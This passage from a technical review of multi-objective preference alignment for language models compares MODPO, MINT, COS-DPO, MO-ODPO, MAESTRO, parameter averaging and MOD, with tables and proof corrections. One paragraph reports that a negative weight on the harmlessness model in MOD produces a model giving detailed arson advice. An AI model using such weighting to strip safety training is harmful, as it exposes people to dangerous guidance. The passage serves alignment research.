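| 1 | 0.75 | 1.40, 0.86 | 1.40, 0.86 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.46, 1.46 | 0.93, 1.16 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 1.38, 0.90 | 1.08, 1.07 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 1.19, 1.21 | 1.11, 1.11 |

Completeness is the only dimension below target after round 1, so it gets all the weight in round 2. By round 4 the weights are almost equal, which is the best choice here because no policy can score above 1.20 on both dimensions. The target of 1.3 is therefore unreachable, but the weights still settle, unlike the multipliers in the earlier example, because the algorithm searches for the policy that comes closest to the target.

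The guarantee compares the distance $D$ from the target set with the smallest distance that any policy can achieve. With $M$ preference pairs per dimension and $T$ rounds,

$$D(\tilde\pi_T) - \min_\pi D(\pi) \leq \tilde O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt M}\right) + \tilde O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt T}\right),$$

where $\tilde\pi_T$ is the returned policy and the notation hides constants and logarithms. The proof assumes that each reward is a linear function of known features, and the constant in the data term becomes very large if the pairs say little about some combination of features.

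A separate result gives a lower bound on the score of the worst dimension. If $c^*$ is the highest level that all $n$ dimensions can reach together, aiming at $c$ gives a worst score of at least $c^* - (\sqrt n + 1)\,|c^* - c|$. In the example, $c^* = 1.20$ and $c = 1.3$, so the worst score is guaranteed to be only at least 0.96. The guarantee is stronger when $c$ is closer to $c^*$, but developers don't know $c^*$ in advance.

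The experiments used a version that needs less computation, but the guarantee doesn't exactly apply to it. Xiong and Singh trained one Llama 2 7B model per objective by reinforcement learning, then combined the models' predictions with MOD for seven rounds, estimating the scores from 100 samples. They compared the result with that of MOD when it used the importance weights directly. The table shows the distance from the target set at $p = 0.5$; smaller distances are better.

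| Weight on harmlessness | With helpfulness: new method | With helpfulness: MOD | With humour: new method | With humour: MOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.229 | 0.808 | 0.335 | 0.337 |
| 0.3 | 0.051 | 0.079 | 0.578 | 0.572 |
| 0.5 | 0.015 | 0.103 | 0.720 | 0.723 |
| 0.7 | 0.067 | 0.800 | 0.630 | 0.722 |
| 0.9 | 0.184 | 1.137 | 0.217 | 0.396 |

The gains were large for helpfulness, but three of the five humour comparisons were practically ties. MOD might also have come closer with other weights, since the new method adds only a way to find suitable weights.

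Xiong and Singh compared their method with reinforcement learning on the lower of the two rewards. Their method's lower score was better on harmlessness and helpfulness (0.034 against −0.135) but worse on harmlessness and humour (1.097 against 1.146). These results are mixed and come from comparisons without repeated runs, so they don't establish that the method does better on the worst dimension.

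### Choosing pairs by their lower score

A policy can average well on every dimension while giving few balanced answers. A policy that chooses between the short and the long answer by coin toss averages 1 on both accuracy and completeness, although every answer scores 0 on one of them. *MINT* (Tu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by applying the minimum to each response.

For each turn of a dialogue, MINT samples eight candidate replies, and a judge model scores each one from 0 to 1 on two objectives. The candidate with the highest minimum score becomes the winner and the one with the lowest becomes the loser, with ties broken by the sum of the scores. MINT drops pairs whose minimums differ by less than 0.25 and trains on the rest with the ordinary DPO loss. It therefore ranks a reply that scores 0.55 on both objectives above one that scores 0.9 and 0.3, even though the second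 has the higher sum.

The losing candidate isn't always the most lopsided one, although Tu and colleagues describe it that way. A reply that scores 0.1 on both objectives is balanced, but it would lose to one that scores 0.9 and 0.2. The choice of loser also depends on the judge's scales. If the judge scores warmth generously and practical help strictly, the minimum will nearly always be the practical help score, and warmth will hardly count.

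The first test was emotional support, with practical help and emotional quality as the objectives. Compared with the supervised model it started from, MINT raised practical help from 0.53 to 0.72 and emotional quality from 0.47 to 0.71 on 406 turns from held-out conversations. On average, the lower of the two scores rose from 0.37 to 0.64, and the gap between them fell from 0.26 to 0.16. In price negotiations, where the objectives were a good deal for the seller and a warm tone, the lower score rose from 0.58 to 0.66 and the gap fell from 0.18 to 0.14.

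MINT therefore met its goal on these measures, but the experiments don't show that choosing by the minimum caused the gains. Training on the best of eight replies could raise both scores under other selection rules too, and Tu and colleagues report no run that chose by the sum instead. The same judge chose the pairs and graded the results, so part of the improvement may reflect that judge's own preferences.

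The benefit was less stable in complete conversations with a simulated partner. MINT's lead over the supervised model in the minimum score was 0.24 on the opening turn and 0.15 over ten turns. Against the original model, before any supervised training, MINT led by 0.33 on the opening turn, but the lead had gone by the fifth. Over whole conversations, the original model was slightly ahead, at 0.315 against 0.292, because it started out warm but unhelpful and became more helpful, while MINT lost some of its warmth. In negotiation, the lead shrank from 0.08 on the first turn to almost nothing over eight turns. Tu and colleagues conclude that the method helps only while the model it started from remains unbalanced.

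## Serving many weightings without retraining

MODPO and the reinforcement learning approach both train a new model for every weighting. On a grid with steps of 0.1, two dimensions have 11 weightings, three have 66 and five have 1,001. Zhou and colleagues needed four GPU hours per model for their safety experiment, and at that rate the five-dimension grid would take about 4,000 GPU hours. To avoid this, developers can train one model that takes the weighting as an input, average the parameters of models trained on single dimensions, or combine those models' output probabilities during generation.

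| Approach | Training runs for $n$ dimensions | Models run for each response | Reaches the weighted optimum in theory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model per weighting | One per weighting | 1 | Yes, with MODPO or reinforcement learning |
| Weights as an input | 1 | 1 | Only if the training objective has that optimum and one network can serve every weighting |
| Averaged parameters | $n$ | 1, after merging | Not in general |
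| Combined probabilities | $n$ | $n$ | Yes for whole responses, approximately when generating token by token |

### Feeding the weights to the network

Ren, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *COS-DPO*, train a single model on randomly chosen weightings. Each step draws a weighting, feeds it to the network along with the prompts, and lowers the weighted sum of the DPO losses. Over many steps, this minimises

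$$\mathbb{E}_{w \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)}\Big[\sum_k w_k\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \cdot, w); \mathcal{D}_k\big)\Big].$$

$\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)$ is the Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over weights that sum to one. With $\alpha = 1$ for every dimension, all weightings are equally likely. Smaller values favour weightings concentrated on a few dimensions, and larger ones favour equal weights.

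A language model takes tokens as input, so COS-DPO has to convert the preference weights into a form the model can use. Two small networks turn the weights into two matrices, and the product of these matrices rescales, entry by entry, a block of eight trainable vectors placed before the prompt.

If COS-DPO's network could learn a separate policy for every weighting, each policy would match the one that loss weighting produces, so COS-DPO also averages label probabilities instead of rewards.

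Ren and colleagues tested the method on helpfulness and harmlessness labels from PKU-SafeRLHF. They compared it with 11 loss-weighted models, one for each weighting, and with DPO soups, which average the parameters of DPO models each trained on one dimension. The covered area in the table is the region of outcomes that a method's results match or beat, up to a limit of 1.1 on each dimension's error.

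| Method | Covered area, GPT-2 | Training time, GPT-2 | Covered area, Alpaca-7B | Training time, Alpaca-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model per weighting | 0.177 | 4.2 hours | 0.169 | 26.2 hours |
| DPO soups | 0.184 | 0.8 hours | 0.143 | 4.8 hours |
| COS-DPO | 0.194 | 0.4 hours | 0.169 | 2.4 hours |

COS-DPO did at least as well as the separate models in about a tenth of the time. But the errors are cross-entropies on stored pairs, so the test doesn't measure how good the models' own answers were. If these cross-entropies are ordinary DPO losses, an untrained model has a loss of 0.69 on both dimensions and already covers an area of 0.166. The gains on Alpaca-7B would then be tiny, and averaging would have done worse than no training.

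Ren and colleagues also show how to change $\beta$ after training. The DPO loss depends only on $\beta$ times the log-ratio to the reference, so multiplying $\beta$ by $c$ divides the best log-ratio by $c$:

$$\log \pi_{c\beta} = \Big(1 - \frac{1}{c}\Big) \log \pi_{\text{ref}} + \frac{1}{c} \log \pi_{\beta} + \text{constant}.$$

In the gas question, setting $c = 0.5$ squares the short answer's odds, which raises its probability from 73% to 88%, just as halving $\beta$ before training would. The rule assumes that training reached the minimum. In a search-ranking task, rescaled models produced fronts similar to those of models trained at the new $\beta$.

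### Writing the weights in the prompt

MO-ODPO, the method of Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, states the weights in words and numbers at the start of the prompt. It needs a reward model for each dimension but no stored pairs. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a weighting from a Dirichlet distribution and round it to one decimal place.
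2. Add the weights to the prompt and sample two responses from the current policy.
3. Score both responses with every reward model, using the original prompt without the weights.
4. Mark the response with the higher weighted score as the winner.
5. Take a step on the ordinary DPO loss for this pair.

Because the responses are fresh, the training data change with the policy. But the loss uses only the order of the two scores, so the best-fitting reward gap is infinite, as it was for the labels from fixed scores described earlier. Different weightings can also produce identical labels. In the example with short, balanced and long answers, any weight on accuracy between 0.5 and 0.75 ranks the balanced answer first and the long one last. MO-ODPO would therefore give the model no training signal to behave differently at 0.55 and 0.7, although the weighted optima differ. With many possible responses,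 a change in the weights is more likely to reverse the order of some pair.

Gupta and colleagues trained two sizes of Google's PaLM 2 on dialogues, for helpfulness and harmlessness, and on Reddit summaries, for quality and factual consistency. MO-ODPO's Pareto front dominated those of rewarded soups, RiC and reinforcement learning with the weights in the prompt. It did not dominate the front from averaging models trained by online DPO, which reached higher rewards on each single dimension but gave worse trade-offs in between. When another language model judged the answers, MO-ODPO's win rates were 3% to 15% higher than its competitors'.

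Each method used a similar amount of computation in these comparisons. MO-ODPO trained one model for two epochs, while the averaging methods trained two models for one epoch each. With two dimensions, MO-ODPO's practical advantage over averaging was therefore the lack of a merging step, not faster training.

The results depended heavily on the distribution of training weights. In dialogue, a small $\alpha$ produced a model that could be helpful or harmless but could not balance the two. In summarisation, a large $\alpha$ produced a model that made nearly the same trade-off whatever the weights in the prompt. The best values of $\alpha$ were 1.0 for dialogue and 0.7 for summarisation.

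Lee and colleagues could not reproduce the wide fronts with Llama 2 7B and LoRA, even after four epochs. They attribute the failure to their setup, because Gupta and colleagues trained all the parameters of a larger model. They also suggest that the starting model has to produce responses that already differ on both dimensions, since otherwise changing the weighting doesn't change which response wins.

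### Training on the weightings served worst

Lee and colleagues' own method, MAESTRO (October 2026), adjusts the distribution of weights during training. It also puts the weights in the prompt, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", but it trains with reinforcement learning instead of DPO. Leaving out the KL penalty, its objective is

$$\max_\theta\; \min_{\alpha}\; \mathbb{E}_{w \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)}\big[S_w(\theta)\big],$$

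where $S_w(\theta)$ is the expected weighted reward when the prompt states the weights $w$, and $\alpha$ now has a separate entry for each dimension.

Each iteration has two parts. The first samples eight prompts with weightings from the current distribution and scores the model's responses relative to one another. It then updates each entry of $\alpha$ by

$$\alpha_i \leftarrow \alpha_i\, e^{-\eta g_i},$$

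where $g_i$ estimates how fast the expected score rises with $\alpha_i$. This makes weightings with low scores more common. The second part draws 64 prompts with weightings from the new distribution and updates the policy.

A weighting can score low even when more training wouldn't help. In the three-answer example without a KL penalty, a perfect policy scores 2 when all the weight is on one dimension, but only 1.5 when the weight on accuracy is between 0.25 and 0.75. MAESTRO would keep favouring those middle weightings even though the policy could not improve on them. Sampling by the shortfall from the best achievable score would avoid this, but developers don't know that score in advance.

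A proposition relates the single model to the best model for each weighting. Let $V^*(w)$ be the highest expected weighted reward that the network could reach if it had to serve only the weights $w$. Suppose that one conditioned model satisfies

$$S_w(\theta^*) \geq V^*(w) - \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } w.$$

Then its worst-case score is within $\varepsilon$ of the best worst-case score any conditioned model can achieve, because no model can score above $V^*(w)$ at any weighting and this one is never more than $\varepsilon$ below it. If $\varepsilon = 0$ and all the weights are positive, its policy is also Pareto optimal among those the network can produce.

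A good worst-case score doesn't guarantee that a model follows the user's weights, as Lee and colleagues point out. In the three-answer example, a model that ignores the weights and always gives the balanced answer scores 1.5 under every weighting. This is the best possible worst-case score if the minimisation can pick out any single weighting, but the model still loses half a unit for someone who cares only about accuracy.

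The proposition also does not establish how small $\varepsilon$ can be. Lee and colleagues split $\varepsilon$ into the shortfall from sharing one network, which includes the effect of imperfect training, and the reward lost because of the KL penalty. The gap between the shared network and separately trained models is only a lower limit on $\varepsilon$, because the separate models may also fall short of $V^*$.

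In experiments with Llama 2 7B, MAESTRO's Pareto front matched or exceeded that of 11 separately trained models, which together took 101.9 GPU hours to train. The table compares MAESTRO with methods that use less compute, on helpfulness and harmlessness in BeaverTails. Bone soups is a variant of rewarded soups that trains its component models on uneven mixtures of the rewards. Panacea, from Zhong and colleagues, feeds the preference weights into small matrices added throughout the network.

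| Method | GPU hours | Covered area | Score at the worst-served weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 18.5 | 8.79 | 0.29 |
| Bone soups | at least 18.8 | 9.48 | 0.41 |
| RiC | 20.1 | 6.60 | 0.02 |
| Panacea | 20.4 | 7.72 | 0.32 |
| MAESTRO | 9.0 | 10.59 | 0.76 |

MAESTRO took about as much compute as a single run for one weighting. On summaries, its lead in covered area shrank to almost nothing (1.478 against 1.470 for Bone soups), and Bone soups had a better score at the worst-served weighting.

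To isolate the effect of the changing distribution, Lee and colleagues also trained the same model with three fixed distributions. The adaptive version was only modestly better on harmlessness and helpfulness, but better by a much larger margin on humour and helpfulness, where the fixed distribution that had worked best on the first pair was the worst of the three. The update for $\alpha$ needs only weights, responses and rewards, all of which MO-ODPO also produces, so a DPO version seems feasible, though Lee and colleagues don't report testing one.

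All these methods still need someone to supply the weights. *Preference Orchestrator* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trains a small network to predict them from the prompt. The training targets come from the preferred response's reward scores, and dimensions with higher scores get more weight. This rule is questionable because a response may score highly on a dimension that is easy to satisfy but not important to the user.

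### Averaging the parameters

Rewarded soups, the method of Rame and colleagues, trains one model per dimension from the same starting point and averages their parameters:

$$\theta(w) = \sum_k w_k\, \theta_k.$$

DPO soups do the same with models trained by DPO. A new weighting needs no training, and the merged model takes no more compute to run than any other. But a service that receives different weights with every request must merge the parameters each time or store many merged copies. Gupta and colleagues argue that this takes too much compute or storage as the number of dimensions grows.

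Averaging parameters makes sense when training changes them only slightly, because log-probabilities then change almost linearly with the parameters. Averaging the parameters therefore roughly averages the log-probabilities, which is the right way to combine policies under the KL-penalised objective, as the next method shows.

### Combining the output probabilities

Multi-objective decoding (MOD), from Shi and colleagues, relies on the formula for the single-dimension optimum, $\pi_k \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r_k/\beta}$. Raising each optimum to the power of its weight and multiplying them gives

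$$\prod_k \pi_k(y \mid x)^{w_k} \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\sum_k w_k} \exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_k w_k\, r_k(x,y)\Big) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r_w(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The weights sum to one, so the reference policy appears once, and the result is the weighted optimum after rescaling. The formula requires all the component models to have the same reference policy and $\beta$.

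The product can favor a compromise that is unlikely under every component model. In the three-answer example at $\beta = 0.1$, the accuracy optimum and the completeness optimum each give the balanced answer a probability of 0.7%. At equal weights, the product gives it a probability of 99%, because the accuracy optimum almost never gives the long answer and the completeness optimum almost never gives the short one.

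This works because the KL penalty leaves some probability on every response, so each model's probabilities show how it ranks the responses below its top one. Without a penalty, each model would put all its probability on its top-ranked response, and the two models would contain no evidence that a balanced response exists. Shi and colleagues prove that no method of combining the models is reliable in that case. They also extend the formula to other penalties, provided these become infinitely steep as a response's probability approaches zero.

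### What token-by-token decoding leaves out

The product formula applies to whole responses, but language models generate one token at a time. MOD picks the next token $s$ that maximises

$$\prod_k \pi_k(s \mid x, y_{<t})^{w_k},$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the text so far. The exact next-token probability under the weighted optimum has another factor:

$$\pi_w(s \mid x, y_{<t}) \;\propto\; \prod_k \pi_k(s \mid x, y_{<t})^{w_k} \;\times\; \sum_{z} \prod_k \pi_k(z \mid x, y_{<t}, s)^{w_k}.$$

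The sum runs over every possible continuation $z$. It equals 1 when the models assign the same probabilities to every continuation and is smaller when their probabilities differ. MOD leaves the sum out because nobody can compute it, so the method can choose tokens that lead to text on which the models' probabilities conflict.

Suppose two models with equal weights both begin an answer with A 45% of the time and with B 55%. After A, both always finish the same way. After B there are two possible endings, and each model gives a different one 90% probability. The product is 0.45 for the answer that starts with A and $0.55 \times \sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1} = 0.165$ for each answer that starts with B. After rescaling, the weighted optimum gives the A answer 58% and each B answer 21%, but MOD begins with B because B is more likely at the first step. Keeping several partial answers, as Shi and colleagues'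 algorithm allows, would avoid the mistake here.

MOD also looks for the single most probable response instead of sampling. Shi and colleagues prove that no response with an equal or higher weighted reward is more likely under the reference policy. The theorem assumes an exact search over responses, and they acknowledge that decoding token by token may do worse. Because they did not sample, they could not measure the KL divergence from the reference policy, so they report only rewards.

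### Why averaged parameters can miss the optimum

Averaging parameters and multiplying probabilities are equivalent if the component models differ only in their final linear layer. For other networks, Shi and colleagues prove that there may be no averaging weights that produce the weighted optimum.

Their example has three possible responses, each of which earns one unit on its own dimension and nothing on the others. The reference policy is uniform and $\beta = 1$. The network has two layers, and in the optimal model for dimension $k$, one parameter in each layer is 1 and the rest are 0. Averaging these models with weights $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \lambda_3$ multiplies two averaged layers together, so the scores that determine the response probabilities are

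$$(\lambda_1^2,\; \lambda_2^2,\; \lambda_3^2).$$

If the user's weights are 0, $\tfrac13$ and $\tfrac23$, the optimal scores are $t$, $t+\tfrac13$ and $t+\tfrac23$ for some $t$, since adding a constant changes nothing. Matching them would require

$$\sqrt{t} + \sqrt{t+\tfrac13} + \sqrt{t+\tfrac23} = 1,$$

but the left side is already 1.39 at $t = 0$.

Averaging loses little in this example. With the user's own weights, it gives a KL-penalised score 0.005 below the optimum, a gap equal to about 13% of the possible improvement over the reference policy. The theorem shows that averaging has no general guarantee, but it doesn't show that averaging usually fails badly.

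Shi and colleagues also built a case in which the weakness of averaging is more visible. Reversing the signs of both the query and key matrices in an attention layer leaves a model's output unchanged, because only their product matters. But averaging the altered matrices with another model's can cancel them out. When they reversed the signs in two layers of one T5 model, MOD was unaffected and clearly outperformed averaging. Training from a shared starting point is unlikely to flip the signs this way, but the test shows that averaging depends on parameter details that don't affect a model's own behaviour.

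### Errors inherited from the component models

Real component models are not exact optima. Suppose that every model's log-probability for every response is within $L$ of the correct value, and that the KL divergence from the reference policy to each actual or ideal component is at most $C$. Shi and colleagues then bound the combined policy's shortfall on the weighted objective by

$$2\beta\, e^{C} L.$$

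The factor $e^C$ is unnecessary. The errors in the weighted sum of log-probabilities are also at most $L$, and rescaling the probabilities to sum to one adds at most another $L$. The combined log-probabilities are therefore within $2L$ of the correct ones, so the shortfall is at most $2\beta L$.

Even this bound is loose for long responses, because $L$ covers the whole text. An error of 0.05 per token, always in the same direction, adds up to 10 over 200 tokens. At $\beta = 0.1$ the guarantee would then allow a loss of two units of reward.

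For a single pair of responses, an error in one model's implicit reward gap has the same effect as an error in MODPO's margin. But with MOD, the errors of all the component models enter the result, and no further training on preference pairs can correct them.

### How MOD performs

The main test with three dimensions used Llama 2 7B models, each trained by reinforcement learning for helpfulness, harmlessness or humour. At equal weights, MOD's weighted reward was 0.44, compared with 0.39 for averaged parameters. This is the 12.8% improvement that Shi and colleagues report. Results at some of the other weightings were less favourable:

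| Weights on helpfulness / harmlessness / humour | MOD | Averaged parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 / 0.1 / 0.8 | 1.28 | 1.18 |
| 0.2 / 0.4 / 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| equal | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| 0.4 / 0.4 / 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| 0.6 / 0.2 / 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 / 0.1 / 0.1 | 1.19 | 1.27 |

MOD won at seven of the ten mixed weightings, and the three it lost all gave helpfulness at least 40% of the weight. The percentage improvement also has little meaning, because the zero point of a reward is arbitrary. Adding one unit to every reward would shrink it to 3.6% without changing the models.

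A test on HelpSteer used DPO models for helpfulness, complexity and verbosity, and stopped their training early to see how well MOD works with imperfect component models. The average score across five qualities was 59.5 for MOD, 57.8 for parameter averaging, and 59.0 for the best single component model.

MOD can also combine models of different sizes, as long as they share a tokenizer. Shi and colleagues combined a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter chat models. With 75% of the weight on the coding model, the combination scored 45.1% on a programming benchmark, compared with 41.7% for the coding model alone, and its rate of toxic output fell from 5% to 0.6%.

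The same flexibility creates a risk. The weights only have to sum to one, so a user with access to the component models can give the one trained for harmlessness a negative weight and produce a harmful model without further training. With weights of 2 on helpfulness and −1 on harmlessness, the harmlessness score fell from −8.3 to −12.0, and the combined model gave detailed advice on arson.

In the earlier BeaverTails comparison that MODPO narrowly won, MOD generally did better than parameter averaging. Training each DPO or MODPO model took about three hours on two GPUs. MOD needs two of these models to cover 11 weightings, which takes about 12 GPU hours, compared with 66 for training a separate model for each weighting. However, MOD has to run both models for every token it generates.

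## What limited data add to the cost

The compromise cost assumes exactly known rewards. When developers learn the rewards from a limited number of pairs, the best policy for the learned rewards, $\hat\pi_w$, usually differs from the weighted optimum $\pi_w$. With $J_w = \sum_k w_k J_k$ for the weighted score, the estimation cost is the shortfall

$$\varepsilon = J_w(\pi_w) - J_w(\hat\pi_w).$$

*Online Iterative Self-Alignment for Radiology Report Generation* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives an upper bound on this shortfall. Its method, OISA, uses MODPO to train a model that writes reports on chest X-rays. The bound depends on the number of labelled pairs, whereas RACO's convergence theorem concerns the number of training steps. The bound's proof combines a known result about one dataset with a short argument about several datasets, and that argument needs correcting.

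### How accurately the pairs determine a reward

The known result comes from *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023), which assumes that each reward is linear, $r_k(x,y) = \theta_k^\top \phi(x,y)$. The feature vector $\phi(x,y)$ has length at most 1 and contains $d$ known numbers that describe a prompt and a response, such as the activations just before a language model's last layer. The parameter vector $\theta_k$ is unknown and has length at most $B$.

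Suppose dataset $\mathcal{D}_k$ has $M$ pairs. The matrix

$$\Sigma_k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in\mathcal{D}_k} \big(\phi(x,y_w)-\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big(\phi(x,y_w)-\phi(x,y_l)\big)^\top$$

records how much the two responses in a pair tend to differ in each direction of feature space. Let $\hat\theta_k$ be the parameters that make the observed labels most likely, and write $\|v\|_A$ for $\sqrt{v^\top A v}$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

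$$\|\hat\theta_k - \theta_k\|_{\Sigma_k+\lambda I} \le \varrho, \qquad \varrho = C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 M} + \lambda B^2}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is any positive number, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $C$ is a constant that Zhu and colleagues leave unspecified. The number $\gamma$ is the smallest slope of the sigmoid over all possible reward gaps. It is small when gaps can be large, because nearly unanimous labels contain little information about the exact size of a gap.

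The proof uses the fact that the loss has curvature of at least $\gamma$, so parameters far from the true ones fit much worse unless randomness in the labels happens to improve their fit. At the true parameters, this randomness produces a gradient that is an average of $M$ independent terms with mean zero, and its size is about $\sqrt{d/M}$. Dividing that size by $\gamma$ gives the bound.

In the lemma as stated, $\gamma = 1/(2+e^{-B}+e^{B})$, and Xiao and colleagues use the same value. The proof needs $2B in place of $B$, because two feature vectors of length 1 can be a distance of 2 apart. At $B=1$, this correction makes the first part of the error bound 1.9 times as large.

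For any direction $v$, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality turns the lemma into a statement about rewards:

$$\big|(\hat\theta_k-\theta_k)^\top v\big| \le \varrho\, \|v\|_{(\Sigma_k+\lambda I)^{-1}}.$$

The last factor measures coverage and is smaller when coverage is better. It is about ten times as large when only 1% of the pairs differ in the direction $v$ as when all of them do.

### The theorem for several datasets

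Let $\bar\phi(\pi)$ be the average feature vector of the responses that policy $\pi$ gives, taken over all prompts. Xiao and colleagues' theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\varepsilon \le 2\varrho \sum_{k=1}^n w_k\, \|\bar\phi(\pi_w)\|_{(\Sigma_k+\lambda I)^{-1}}.$$

The shortfall is at most twice the estimation error times the weighted sum of the datasets' coverage terms. The theorem assumes perfect optimisation, so it leaves out losses from imperfect training.

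To derive it, write $\hat r_k$ for the learned reward and $\hat J_k$ for the score that uses it. The difference between the two policies' scores on dimension $k$ splits into three parts:

$$J_k(\pi_w)-J_k(\hat\pi_w) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_w}[r_k-\hat r_k] + \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi_w}[\hat r_k - r_k] + \big(\hat J_k(\pi_w)-\hat J_k(\hat\pi_w)\big).$$

The lemma bounds the first two parts by $\varrho$ times the coverage terms of $\pi_w$ and $\hat\pi_w$. Xiao and colleagues drop the third part because the trained policy maximises the learned score. They then assume that the coverage term of $\hat\pi_w$ is no larger than that of $\pi_w$, which gives the factor of 2.

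### Repairing the proof

Dropping the third part is valid when there is only one dimension. With several dimensions, $\hat\pi_w$ maximises the weighted sum of the learned scores but may do worse than $\pi_w$ on any one of those scores.

In the earlier example with short, balanced and long answers, equal weights and $\beta=1$, suppose the developer knows the accuracy rewards exactly but overestimates the completeness rewards by a factor of two. The trained policy then gives the long answer 38% of the time instead of 27%, and its accuracy score falls from 1.20 to 0.90. The single-dimension result, applied to accuracy alone, would bound the loss at zero because the accuracy estimate has no error.

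To fix this, we take the weighted sum over the dimensions before dropping any of the parts. The third parts then sum to $\hat J_w(\pi_w)-\hat J_w(\hat\pi_w)$, which can't be positive. For each dimension, the other two parts combine into $(\theta_k-\hat\theta_k)^\top(\bar\phi(\pi_w)-\bar\phi(\hat\pi_w))$.

The lemma must also hold for all $n$ datasets at once. If each bound fails with probability at most $\delta/n$, the chance that any of them fails is at most $\delta$, so $\log(1/\delta)$ becomes $\log(n/\delta)$. For three datasets and $\delta=0.05$ it rises from 3.0 to 4.1, which hardly matters when $d$ is in the hundreds or thousands. The repaired bound is

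$$\varepsilon \le \varrho \sum_{k=1}^n w_k\, \big\|\bar\phi(\pi_w)-\bar\phi(\hat\pi_w)\big\|_{(\Sigma_k+\lambda I)^{-1}}.$$

It needs no assumption about which policy has better coverage. Xiao and colleagues write only that their inequality "generally holds", because each round's data come from the policy trained in the previous round. But the inequality can easily fail. Adding the same vector to every response's features leaves every reward gap, policy and $\Sigma_k$ unchanged. If the features remain short enough, a developer could choose the vector that makes $\bar\phi(\pi_w)$ zero. The original theorem would then guarantee zero shortfall from any dataset, however small.

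The opposite problem occurs in an example from Zhu and colleagues, where two responses have features $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$. Comparing them gives no information about the first feature, so the coverage term of either response grows without limit as $\lambda$ goes to zero. Their difference is $(0,1)$, and its coverage term stays below 1. The repaired bound depends only on such differences, so it avoids both problems.

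Zhu and colleagues also construct a case where the learned policy chooses a poorly covered response. Of the four possible responses, the fourth is the best. One comparison is between the second and third responses, and all the others are between the first and second. The third is one unit better than the second but loses their only comparison 27% of the time. The fitted reward then usually ranks the first or second response highest. The average loss is at least 0.1, however many pairs the developer collects in these proportions.

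That example has no KL penalty, but it shows why a learned reward can lead a policy towards responses the data barely cover. To prevent this, Zhu and colleagues use a pessimistic method, which judges each policy by the lowest value consistent with the data. They prove a bound for the resulting policy whose only coverage term is for the optimal policy. The bound doesn't apply to OISA's policy because it isn't pessimistic.

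### From the weighted score to each dimension

Even after the repair, the theorem bounds only the shortfall in the weighted sum, so a single dimension can lose more. In the example with overestimated completeness, the weighted shortfall is 0.06, but accuracy loses 0.30 while completeness gains 0.18.

A bound for each dimension follows from the KL identity, by which $\varepsilon = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi_w\|\pi_w)$. Pinsker's inequality says that two distributions with KL divergence $D$ can differ by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$ in the probability they give to any set of responses. If the rewards for dimension $k$ span a range of at most $R_k$ on each prompt, then

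$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi_w}[r_k]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_w}[r_k]\big| \le R_k\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{2\beta}}.$$

The same bound holds on average over many prompts, because the average of square roots is at most the square root of the average. In the example, the bound on the change in expected accuracy reward is 0.34, and the actual change is 0.22.

To include the KL penalty, note that $J_k(\pi) = J_w(\pi)+\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_k-r_w]$. Let $R'_k$ be the range of $r_k-r_w$. Adding the compromise cost then gives a bound on the whole distance from the single-dimension optimum:

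$$J_k(\pi_k)-J_k(\hat\pi_w) \le C_k(w)+\varepsilon+R'_k\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{2\beta}}.$$

For accuracy in the example, this is 0.26 + 0.06 + 0.34 = 0.66, and the true distance is 0.56.

Because the bound grows with the square root of the weighted shortfall, a tight guarantee for each dimension requires a very small shortfall. At $\beta=0.1$, guaranteeing that every expected reward stays within 10% of its range requires a shortfall of at most 0.002. If the shortfall could be 0.2 or more, the bound is no tighter than the full range.

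### An example with 10,000 pairs

The earlier gas question has reward gaps of 1 on accuracy and 2 on completeness. At equal weights and $\beta=0.5$, the weighted optimum gives the long answer 73% of the time. Suppose the answers differ in only one feature, by one unit.

Each dataset has 10,000 pairs. In the accuracy data, every pair compares a short answer with a long one. In the completeness data only 100 pairs do, and the rest compare answers of the same kind. The coverage term is therefore ten times as large for completeness as for accuracy. With $C=1$, $\lambda$ close to zero, 95% confidence and no reward gap above 2, the estimation error is

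$$\varrho = \sqrt{\frac{1+\log 40}{0.105^2\times 10{,}000}} \approx 0.206.$$

Let $q$ be the difference between the two policies' probabilities of giving the short answer. The repaired bound is then

$$\varepsilon \le 0.206\times(0.5\times 1+0.5\times 10)\times q \approx 1.13\,q.$$

The bound is uninformative because it allows a shortfall of 0.83, which is more than the worst possible policy's. That policy always gives the short answer, so its $q$ is 0.73 and its shortfall is 0.66.

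If the completeness data had the same coverage as the accuracy data, the bound would be $0.206\,q$. This would limit the shortfall to about 0.037, and the per-dimension bound would then limit changes to 0.19 in accuracy and 0.38 in completeness, which is loose but useful.

The likely loss is much smaller than the bound suggests, even with poor coverage. The 100 useful comparisons estimate the completeness gap with a standard error of about 0.31, which gives the weighted gap one of about 0.155. An error of that size typically causes a shortfall of 0.005 and changes the expected accuracy reward by about 0.065, close to the 0.07 that the per-dimension bound allows for this shortfall. Most of the slack therefore comes from the bound on $\varepsilon$ rather than the step from $\varepsilon$ to each dimension.

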